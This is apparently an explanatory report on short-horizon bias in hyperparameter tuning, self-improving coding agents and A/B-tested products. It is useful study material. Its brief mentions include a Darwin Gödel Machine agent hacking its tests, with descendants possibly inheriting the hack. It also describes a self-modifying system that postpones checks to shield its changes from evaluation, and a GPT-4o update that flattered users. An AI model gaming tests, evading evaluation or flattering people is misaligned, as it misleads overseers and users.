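Heavy discounting counts the whole future, but at a reduced value. At γ = 0.7 the later points are worth 2.33 in total, so the change looks like a loss of 0.67. At γ = 0.9 they are worth 9, and it looks like a gain of 6. A truncated evaluation window excludes everything after the cut-off, so the same change scores −1 over three steps and +1 over five. The difference matters most for rare, large consequences. A bonus of 1,000 points that arrives 15 steps later is still worth 4.7 at γ = 0.7, which is enough to reverse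 the decision, while a three-step window excludes a bonus of any size at that distance.

*Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2020) defines step-by-step greedy choice by H, the number of training steps a system takes before each update of its settings. In a non-greedy method, H equals T, the number of steps in the full run. A greedy method splits the run into many short problems, with H much smaller than T, and solves each from where the previous one ended. Because it never compares whole sequences of settings, the overall plan can be poor even if every decision is correct for its own window.

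DeepMind's self-tuning actor-critic takes into account rewards roughly 200 game steps ahead, but it tunes its settings based on their effect after only one weight update. A higher discount factor would therefore not help it detect a setting that slows learning later on.

Designers accept short horizons mainly because long ones take a lot of computation and memory. An outer loop may need thousands of updates, and a full-horizon method has to run all of training for each one. The usual way of computing gradients also stores every intermediate step. According to Micaelli and Storkey, a modern graphics processor could hold only about 10 training steps of a large network in memory, while a standard image-recognition task needs about 10,000.

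### The noisy quadratic model

The best-understood case is tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) analysed this case using a model from earlier work by Schaul and colleagues that is simple enough to solve exactly.

In this model the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at zero. Its curvature hᵢ says how steeply it rises in direction i. At each step the optimiser sees a copy of the bowl whose lowest point has shifted at random, with variance σᵢ². The shifts stand for the noise that comes from training on small batches of data. If Aᵢ is the mean square error in direction i (the average squared distance from the true minimum), the expected loss is

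L = ½ Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

No optimiser can remove the part with σᵢ², so the useful measure is the excess loss, ½ Σ hᵢAᵢ. One step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate α changes each error to

Aᵢ′ = (1 − αhᵢ)²Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ²

The old error shrinks by the factor (1 − αhᵢ)², and the noise adds fresh error that grows with the square of the learning rate. The greedy learning rate is the one that gives the lowest expected loss after the next step:

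α = Σ hᵢ²Aᵢ / Σ hᵢ³(Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

Because of the squares and cubes, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature gets a ten-thousandth of the weight in the numerator and a millionth in the denominator. Steep directions therefore almost entirely determine the greedy rate, even when most of the remaining loss lies in the flat ones.

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and both have a noise variance of 1. Their mean square errors start at 1 and 400, so the excess loss starts at ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. The table lists the excess loss under four schedules.

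| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 110 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 2.04 | 1.63 |
| 1 throughout | 2.14 | 0.72 |
| Greedy, recalculated at every step | 1.96 | 1.66 |
| 1 for 100 steps, then 0.1 for 10 | 2.14 | 0.35 |

After ten steps, a constant rate of 0.1 looks better than a constant rate of 1, but after 110 steps it has left more than twice the excess loss. The loss function is the same at both times, and it is the one the designer cares about. At a rate of 1, noise keeps the error in the steep direction at 1, whereas a rate of 0.1 quickly brings it down to about 0.05, an early gain of nearly half a point. But the error in the flat direction falls by 2 per cent per step at the higher rate and by only 0.2 per cent at the lower one, so the higher rate overtakes at step 15.

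The greedy schedule does best at ten steps and worst at 110. Its rate starts at 0.52, falls to about 0.12 within ten steps and ends below 0.07. The best schedule in the table allows noise in the steep direction while it makes progress in the flat one, then removes the noise at the end.

A fairer short test runs each constant rate for ten steps, then gives both candidates another ten at 0.1 before comparing them. The run that began at 1 then has an excess loss of 1.69, against 1.95 for the run that used 0.1 throughout, so the ranking is correct after only 20 steps. Wu and colleagues plotted a similar comparison in 1,000 dimensions. Small learning rates gave lower losses after a fixed number of steps, but larger initial rates gave lower losses after a further 50 steps of decaying rates.

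### Why the bias needs noise and uneven curvature

Without noise, a high learning rate has no early disadvantage in this example. A rate of 1 eliminates the error in the steep direction in one step, and after ten steps the excess loss is 1.64, compared with 2.02 for a rate of 0.1, so the short test picks the better rate. Martens and Grosse, cited by Wu and colleagues, have a stronger result for noiseless bowls in general. If the system greedily chooses both the learning rate and the momentum (the share of the previous step that carries over into the next), no other sequence of choices reaches a lower loss.

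Greedy choice is again optimal when there is noise but only one direction. If the curvature, noise variance and starting error are all 1, the greedy rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the error falls to the same values. Wu and colleagues prove that this kind of schedule is best for plain gradient descent at every horizon. This is because a single number describes the state, and a smaller error now always permits a smaller error later. The same holds in many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise.

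The conflict appears when training is noisy and the loss is steeper in some directions than in others. The same learning rate then applies to steep directions, where it should be low to suppress noise, and to flat ones, where it should be high to make progress. Most neural network training meets both conditions.

In their main test of the model, Wu and colleagues trained for 250 steps on a bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 directions of very uneven curvature. They compared a schedule of learning rates and momenta fitted to minimise the final loss, the greedy schedule, and the best single pair of fixed values. The final loss was 4.25 for the fitted schedule, 42.19 for the fixed values and 63.86 for the greedy schedule, so continual greedy adjustment was worse than no adjustment. The fitted schedule kept its learning rate high for the first 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions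 hardly fell, and then lowered it. When they repeated the test without noise, the greedy and fitted schedules matched.

### The same bias in real networks

A quadratic bowl is a crude picture of a neural network, so Wu and colleagues also tuned real ones. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a learning rate that follows

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

The outer loop adjusted the starting rate α₀ and the decay exponent β to minimise the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best β for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best β for 20,000, so the rate decayed much faster. When each schedule was run for the full 20,000 steps, the one fitted to 100 steps finished with a training loss over a thousand times higher than the one fitted to 20,000. Classification error differed less, but the schedule fitted to 1,000 steps still had noticeably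 worse test error than those fitted to more steps.

A self-tuning system usually adjusts its settings during a single run, so their online experiment is closer to the subject of this report. They trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Every ten training steps, the outer loop retuned the learning rate and momentum based on results five steps ahead. The learning rate soon became very small, even from widely different starting values. Progress slowed, and a fixed learning rate chosen by hand did better.

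Since noise helps cause the bias, they also tried removing it from the lookahead by using the same batch of data for all five steps. The system then chose learning rates so high that training became unstable. The actual training was still noisy, but the lookahead no longer accounted for that noise.

In both experiments the researchers gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical, so that any failure would come from the objective and not from a weak search. They warn against relying on a tuner that performs well only because it optimises its short-term objective badly, since any improvement to it would make the results worse. Micaelli and Storkey report that greedy tuning works in roughly this way in practice, because people start from good hand-picked values and let the outer loop change them very slowly. Krakovna and colleagues made the same point about loopholes in a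 reward.

### Differentiating through the whole run

The direct remedy is to measure the final result and work out how each earlier setting affected it. This takes a lot of memory, and the estimated effect of any one setting is extremely noisy because a tiny change early in training can lead to a completely different network 10,000 steps later.

Micaelli and Storkey dealt with memory by carrying the derivatives forward alongside the training run instead of storing the run and working backwards. To reduce the noise, they used one value of a setting for W neighbouring steps and averaged its estimated effects over them. If E₁ is the mean square error of the estimate for a single step, the error after sharing is at most

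E₁ × (1 + c(W − 1))/W + ε²(W² − 1)/12

Here c is the largest correlation between the noise at different steps, and ε is the most the true effect can change from one step to the next. Sharing over more steps averages out more noise, but it also averages out real differences between steps. With E₁ = 0.25, c = 0 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.015 for W = 25 and about 0.086 for W = 100.

The sharing was essential on harder data. With a separate learning rate for every step, full-horizon tuning worked on MNIST but chose rates that were far too high on SVHN (photographed house numbers). On CIFAR-10, the complete method tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) over about 10,000 training steps. Its test accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than that of a greedy gradient method. It also matched the best settings known from a compute-heavy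 grid search within 3 hours, while the next best automatic method took 60 hours. Because it had to train the network several times, it suits a designer preparing a schedule better than a system that has only one run. Memory also limited it to about 1,000 settings for that network, while greedy methods can handle millions.

### Learning from a slightly older self

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to look further ahead during a single run. An ordinary tuner updates the network K times and asks how the settings could have made the loss lower at that point. Theirs proceeds as follows:

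1. It updates the network K times with the current settings.
2. It continues for L − 1 further updates with the same settings, then takes one step on the ordinary loss.
3. It treats the resulting network as a fixed target.
4. It changes the settings so that K updates would have brought the network closer to that target.

Because the target is fixed, the method doesn't have to differentiate through the extra updates, so looking further ahead takes relatively little computation. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes the effect as encouraging the learner to reach the target policy in fewer steps. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) later used the same technique to reduce myopia in networks that represent images and other signals.

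Flennerhag and colleagues applied the method to the self-tuning actor-critic of Zahavy and colleagues and left the agent's own updates unchanged. On the 57 Atari games, the median score rose from about 350 to about 610 per cent of human level. When they tested the method's components separately, they found that only about 30 per cent of the improvement came from looking further ahead. The rest came from a better-behaved update for the target and a better measure of distance to it.

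In another experiment by Flennerhag and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world collected two kinds of object, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 100,000 steps. The tuning was myopic if the horizon was too short, but the agent couldn't adapt quickly after a swap if it was too long. They also found that tuning could break down if all L extra updates used the learned settings, without the final step on the ordinary loss, which suggests that a system using its own future as the target needs something outside its learned settings to keep that target sensible.

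### Selecting for the rate of improvement

Population-based training, which tunes settings without gradients, runs many copies of a network at once with different settings. At regular intervals, the worst performers copy the weights and settings of better ones and alter the settings at random. This selection is greedy because it depends on current performance. Lowering the learning rate usually raises accuracy immediately, so copies that lower it early win the next comparison, and their settings spread through the population.

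Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, split the population into groups. Networks in one group still compete on current accuracy. Networks in the other groups compete on how fast a copy of each improves when a separate worker trains it with settings from the group below. A network with a high learning rate can win despite mediocre accuracy if it improves quickly once the rate drops. This test resembles the extra ten steps at a low rate in the quadratic example.

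Researchers compared ordinary population-based training with a less greedy version by tuning the learning rate for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection. They ran five experiments per method, each with 50 workers, then trained new networks with the resulting schedules. The schedules from the ordinary version gave an average test accuracy of 71.7 per cent, compared with 76.5 for the less greedy version and 76.6 for a hand-designed schedule with a tuned overall scale. The less greedy version therefore closed nearly all of the gap to the hand-designed schedule but did not beat it. It also did better than the ordinary version on two simulated walking tasks.

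Dalibard and Jaderberg say the repair assumes that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will finish better. The rate of improvement is therefore also an early proxy for the final result, though in these experiments it was a better one than current accuracy.

### Learned optimisers in 2026

A learned optimiser updates weights with a small neural network instead of a hand-written rule. It can have the bias even without an explicit learning rate because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a learned rule can contain a hidden schedule that favours early progress.

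Much of the recent work uses persistent evolution strategies, a technique in which the outer loop makes small random changes to the optimiser and measures which ones lower the loss. It works in short segments but keeps a running total of the random changes since the start of the run, so it can attribute losses to changes made many segments earlier. The technique's estimates are unbiased, unlike those from a window that is cut short. *Celo2* (2026) uses it to update the optimiser after every segment without restarting the inner run.

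Researchers still have to choose how long the training runs should be. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) either draws the length at random, on a logarithmic scale, or starts with short runs and gradually lengthens them. It warns that very long runs early in training may make the optimiser unstable. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) keeps training short, at 160 steps per round, and instead extends the span of the optimiser's memory. Its six memory slots cover the last 63 steps during training, but the whole of a much longer run in use. The longer memory does not by itself remove the bias, because the training objective still covered only short runs.

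### When a short horizon does little harm

*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) presents a deliberately short-sighted tuner that adjusts the settings every ten training steps, based on the last five. When the settings started at random values, the tuner usually gave much better average results than leaving them fixed.

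Clarke and colleagues then checked how much a longer view would help. On three small regression tasks, with training cut to 200 steps, a tuner that used the whole run clearly beat one that used only the previous five steps. Average test error fell from 30 to 14 on UCI Energy, and by 38 and 51 per cent on the other two. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using the whole of a 1,000-step run did not improve average test loss. They speculate that simple regression problems resemble the quadratic bowl more closely, while harder ones have many similar local optima in which any tuner can get stuck.

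On UCI Energy with 4,000 training steps, the full-horizon tuner had an average error of 5.2, against 0.93 for the short-horizon tuner. This does not show that a short horizon is better in itself, because the full-horizon tuner updated its settings only 30 times, while the short-horizon tuner did so 400 times. Each full-horizon update required a complete training run, so that tuner still used about 30 times as much computation in total. This is a reason to use short horizons when computation is limited, since many slightly biased corrections can help more than a few accurate ones.

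The same paper tested tuning a separate learning rate for every weight, because the quadratic model suggests that one rate can't suit both steep and flat directions. This lowered the average error on UCI Energy from 0.96 to 0.6, but it raised the loss on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues had suggested rescaling the directions to even out the curvature, or using larger batches to reduce the noise. They left open whether existing methods could do either well enough.

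The kind of setting being tuned also matters. In *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) tuned the weights that a network gives to 5,000 training tasks about protein function, and separately the distortions applied to heart recordings during training. Their outer loop looked only one step into the final stage of training, yet improved results in both cases. On the protein tasks, the area under the ROC curve (where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) rose from 74.7 to 78.6. In the heart experiments, looking more steps ahead made little difference.

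Raghu and colleagues explain this by separating settings that change how fast training approaches its end point from settings that change the end point itself. A learning rate mostly affects speed, and a low one reduces loss quickly at first but slows later progress. Task weights change what the network is learning, so their early and late effects are more likely to agree. This explanation fits the experiments, but early and late effects can still disagree when a setting changes the end point. For example, a self-tuning agent that spends time writing tests or organising its memory also changes what it can eventually do, but the benefit comes later, so a short measurement window will include only the time spent.

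## Choosing self-modifications by their immediate score

When a program rewrites its own code, it changes how well it does its task and how well it can make the next rewrite. A test straight after the change mostly measures the first effect. The second appears only in later versions, so a system that keeps whichever rewrite scores best immediately will mostly miss it, much as a tuner that measures results only five training steps ahead misses later effects.

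### Proofs and track records

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that avoids this problem in theory. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for mathematical proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that

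utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the current program

Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes every better rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that passes this test is therefore better than waiting for another one. The proof also covers the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove within its time and memory. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some real improvements may be unprovable from its axioms. Proof is also unavailable for ordinary software agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a testing tool designed for one coding agent may confuse another, and nobody has axioms that settle such questions in advance. The guarantee also depends on the utility function. If its utility were the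 points in the boat-racing game, a Gödel machine could prove that circling in the lagoon is a good strategy.

An earlier method relies on a track record instead of a proof. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, let a system modify itself freely but check its reward rate from time to time. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, tₖ be the times at which the surviving changes began. After each check, the following must hold:

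R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

The average reward since each surviving change must exceed the average since the previous surviving change. If the latest change fails this test, the system undoes it and tests the previous one. An early change gets credit for all the reward that follows, including reward that came only from later changes.

The timing of the checks still matters. Suppose a system earns 0.20 per step for 100 steps, then makes a change that lowers the rate to 0.18 but prepares for a second change at step 200, after which it earns 0.50. If the system checks at step 200, it has averaged 0.18 per step since the first change and 0.19 since the start, so it undoes the change. If it first checks at step 300, it has averaged 0.34 since the first change and 0.29 since the start, so it keeps both changes.

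Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy looks greedy and that nobody can know in advance how long rewards will take to arrive. They therefore let the system learn when to call a check. In one version, it can postpone the check until it has received a chosen number of further rewards, which also lets it shield its changes from evaluation for a while.

The method assumes that a change that has helped so far will keep helping until the next check. Because it uses only one life history, it can't separate the effect of a change on the reward rate from the effect of easier tasks. In a maze experiment with increasingly distant goals, it still made a fast but erratic learner more reliable. At each version's best learning rate, the learner needed 873,000 steps in total with the checks and 1.82 million without them. It ended with 63 surviving changes instead of 996. At one point it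 had specialised too closely in the simplest program for reaching the fifth goal, and undoing those changes helped it find the sixth.

### An archive of earlier versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues replaces proof with tests on coding benchmarks. It starts from one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change, and works as follows:

1. It picks one or more parents from an archive of earlier agents.
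2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent attempted and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the strongest agents then attempt another 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

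An agent with score a (from 0 to 1) and n working children has a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on a weight with two factors, one that rises with its score and one that falls as it has more children. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.3 and has none gets 0.12. The lower-scoring agent is slightly more likely to become a parent because nobody knows yet what children it could produce.

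Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A variant of the system that always modified the best agent so far reached only 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench, and one that kept only the latest agent reached 23 per cent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a rule that discarded every agent scoring below its parent would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

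These comparisons are expensive to repeat, because one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Zhang and colleagues measured the variation between runs on the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent on a subset of tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The greedy version scored 30 per cent on that subset, so at least on Polyglot, its disadvantage is well outside the usual variation.

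The archive keeps agents that score badly at first, but the system still evaluates each agent by its own score. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that an agent better at coding tasks is also better at rewriting itself, since that is also a coding task.

### How well a score predicts later versions

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption. They compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with SICA, a 2025 system that always modifies its best agent, and with their own system, which judges an agent partly by its descendants. After each search, they recorded the highest pass rate among each agent's descendants and calculated its correlation with the measure the search had used to choose parents. The weighted figures give more influence to agents with more test results behind the prediction.

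| Measure used to choose parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Descendants' results (Huxley) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score was therefore a weak guide to how good its best descendant would be. Squaring the correlations shows that it accounted for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation.

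The advantage of the third measure is harder to interpret because each row comes from a different search, and because it is easier to predict the best descendant with a measure that already includes some descendants. Wang and colleagues reduced this circularity by excluding the agent itself and the whole branch containing its best descendant. Even so, the unweighted figure on SWE-bench, 0.51, is not far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 0.41.

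### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of whichever member of its clade the system would select when the search ends. This value depends on how the search continues and how much of its budget remains. Since nobody can observe it directly, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by dividing the total number of tasks the clade has passed so far by the total number it has attempted.

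Suppose agent A has passed 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants 18 of 60, while agent B has passed 8 of 20 and its descendants 36 of 60.

| Agent | Own pass rate | Descendants' pass rate | Pooled pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 28/80 = 0.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 44/80 = 0.55 |

Greedy selection picks A, and pooled selection picks B. The actual system adds randomness through Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible pass rate for each clade from a distribution that narrows as results accumulate, then expands the agent with the highest draw. Early in a search, B would draw higher than A more than 99 times in 100. If the system used only the agents' own results, A would draw higher about 73 times in 100. Pooling therefore helps partly because it accounts for how an agent's descendants perform and partly because 80 results are less noisy than 20.

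An average can undervalue a clade with one excellent agent. Suppose a clade has ten agents with 20 test results each. Nine pass 20 per cent of their tasks and the tenth passes 90 per cent. The pooled rate is only 27 per cent, although the tenth agent is the one worth keeping. The Huxley-Gödel Machine compensates by giving more tests to agents that do well. If the nine weak agents attempt 10 tasks each and the strong one attempts 110, the pooled rate rises to about 59 per cent.

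To make this possible, the system separates testing from rewriting. At each step it either tests an existing agent on one more task or creates a new agent. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

With that budget, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent from 40 to 56.7 per cent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. Starting from the same agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent and SICA reached 50. On Polyglot, all three systems started at 20.3 per cent and reached 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 per cent respectively. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is only two tasks, which is weak evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produces better agents. The saving in computation is clearer. It used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the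 Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231 and 2,385, though some of the saving comes from running tests and rewrites in parallel. Wang and colleagues used cheaper language models than the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments and spent about $5,000 on all three methods together.

A larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the version that people have checked for solvability, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent also improved from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent on tasks from a related benchmark that were not used in the run. The second gain is better evidence of real coding ability than the first, because the system was not optimising for it.

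### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the exact clade metaproductivity of every agent could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score counts, and nothing earns reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
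- The machine knows the utility function completely, and its proofs use up none of the budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and every self-modification costs exactly one unit.

In this setting, the machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its new child, and can then reach only the chosen agent's descendants. The expected final result of choosing an agent is therefore its clade metaproductivity, so the best decision is to pick the agent with the higher value.

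The proof is short because the theorem assumes knowledge of how every choice will turn out, which is the difficult part. The theorem doesn't show how close the pooled pass rate comes to that ideal. The conference abstract of *Huxley-Gödel Machine* states the result but omits the assumptions, which makes the link sound stronger than it is.

### A longer horizon on the same benchmark

Counting descendants corrects one kind of short-sightedness, because an agent with a mediocre score can still be selected if its descendants do well. But the system still measures those descendants on the same benchmark. If the tests ignore security flaws, introducing them does not lower a clade's pooled rate, no matter how many generations the system counts. If one agent finds a way to hack the tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in a separate experiment, its descendants can inherit the hack and raise the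 clade's pooled rate.

The horizon also remains short for new agents. An agent without children has only its own results, so its pooled rate equals its immediate score. An untested newcomer would beat agent B's clade in about 45 of 100 draws, but one that had passed only 1 of its first 10 tasks would do so in fewer than 1 of 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would give this low-scoring newcomer a better chance, making it about a quarter as likely as B to become a parent if B had three children. Pooling can credit an agent for its descendants only after it has some, so the system still needs another reason to try an unpromising agent first.

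An agent can also help agents outside its own clade. Wang and colleagues define a broader measure, global metaproductivity, that counts an agent's effect on the best result anywhere in the tree, but they set it aside as too hard to estimate. This omission matters more in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the pooled rule for choosing parents but gives the parent more evidence when it rewrites itself. The parent may compare its own attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled a task the parent failed. The child joins the parent's lineage, so its results don't count toward the pooled rate of the agent that supplied the example.

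The richer evidence seems to have helped a great deal. With the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system's Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent without any change to the model's weights. A search can therefore gain a lot from better rewrites, even if its rule for choosing among them stays the same.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The assumption that a better score means better self-modification is weakest outside programming. An agent that learns to write better poems doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore combines two parts in one editable program: a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which rewrites both parts. A hyperagent can change the step that decides what to improve, which was written by people and fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

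One of their experiments shows that hyperagents with the same initial score can differ greatly in their ability to improve. The researchers took hyperagents developed on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Both the original hyperagent and the transferred ones began with a median score of 0. The researchers then froze the meta agents and let each produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The median result over five runs was still 0 for the original and 0.63 for the transferred ones. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.10. Selection by initial score would have rated the two improvement procedures as equal.

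Part of that gap came from learning to present an answer correctly, because the original task agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. In a longer test of 200 iterations, with the meta agent free to change again, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred procedure gave a large head start, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a better final agent.

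Some of the changes helped the system learn from its own history. Hyperagents added logs of past scores and a memory for notes about what had worked. In one run, the system noted that it had made the paper reviewer too lenient. The resulting version accepted 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy was 52 per cent, down from 61 per cent two generations earlier, so the meta agent wrote stricter criteria. This system kept a record of why the change had failed, whereas the success-story algorithm would only have undone it.

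On the two original tasks, hyperagents scored 0.71 on paper review and 0.37 on robot rewards, while the standard Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to those tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. An editable procedure can thus replace some human engineering, but the experiments don't show that it works better than hand adaptation.

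Nearly all of these experiments chose parents by a fixed rule based on each agent's own score and its number of children. In a preliminary test, *Hyperagents* made that rule editable too. The system started by choosing parents at random and soon added bonuses for agents it had rarely tried. Some runs also explored more when progress stalled. The average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant either.

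The evaluator and the tasks stayed fixed, unlike in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where the evaluator can also change. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the system had exhausted what it could learn from a fixed set of tasks. The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

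## Short-term metrics in commercial systems

Online companies choose changes to their products much as a greedy search chooses changes to a coding agent. In an A/B test, they show the current version to one random group of users and a changed version to another, and keep the change if it scores better on some metric. The test acts as an outer loop in which users' behaviour supplies the score. Most such tests last two weeks or less. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 discussion of the industry's problems in which the top concern was how to measure effects that take longer to appear.

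### A bug that raised revenue

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor search results. According to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Two of the executives' main long-term goals for Bing were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement on the closest measures available in a test.

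This happened because people searched again when they didn't find an answer, and clicked more on the advertisements, which looked more relevant beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to its competitors.

They break the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

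A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the user count can't show whether a change is good. Queries per session should usually fall when search improves, although a fall can also mean people are giving up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main metric, because satisfied users come back more often.

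Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. Worse results push queries per session up to 2.2, and the total rises to 22,000. If users later cut back to 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800, below the original 20,000.

The experiment measured the early gains, but the researchers only predicted the later loss of customers. The researchers recognised that the bug was harmful because they could see that the search results were bad. An automatic system that kept every change raising queries and revenue would have kept the bug.

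### Advertisements that users learn to ignore

Google directly measured the delayed effect of showing too many advertisements, or poor ones, on a search page. Users gradually become less likely to click on any advertisement, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. The proxy here is revenue during a short test, which misses this harm because it takes months to develop.

Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 4 per cent immediately, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 6 per cent, with half of that decline occurring in the first 60 days. Revenue is still up by about 3 per cent after two weeks, but the gain disappears after about 89 days, and revenue eventually settles roughly 2 per cent below its starting level.

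In practice, running a test for longer isn't enough to reveal the slow change in users. The immediate effect of the extra advertisements also drifts with the season and with other updates, and even small drifts can hide that change. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways round the problem.

The first is to end the test by giving both groups the same page. Any difference in how they click must then come from what they experienced earlier. However, the result arrives only after the treatment is over, which can take several months.

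The second method adds another group, made up of different users each day, drawn from a large pool who normally see the ordinary page. On any given day, both this group and the long-term group see the changed page, but only the long-term group is used to it. The difference between the two groups shows how much users' habits have changed so far.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) examines ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, with a similar learning rate in every case. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the advertisements users had previously seen or clicked on, including the pages they led to. Google used these findings to change its advertising auction in 2011 and later cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages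 by about half over two years. According to the paper, the cut was good for both users and the business.

The method follows browser cookies, and cookies that survive for months may belong to unusual users, which could bias the results. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would be unlikely to vary so reliably with the quality of the advertisements.

### Ratings as a reward for ChatGPT

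In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreeableness).

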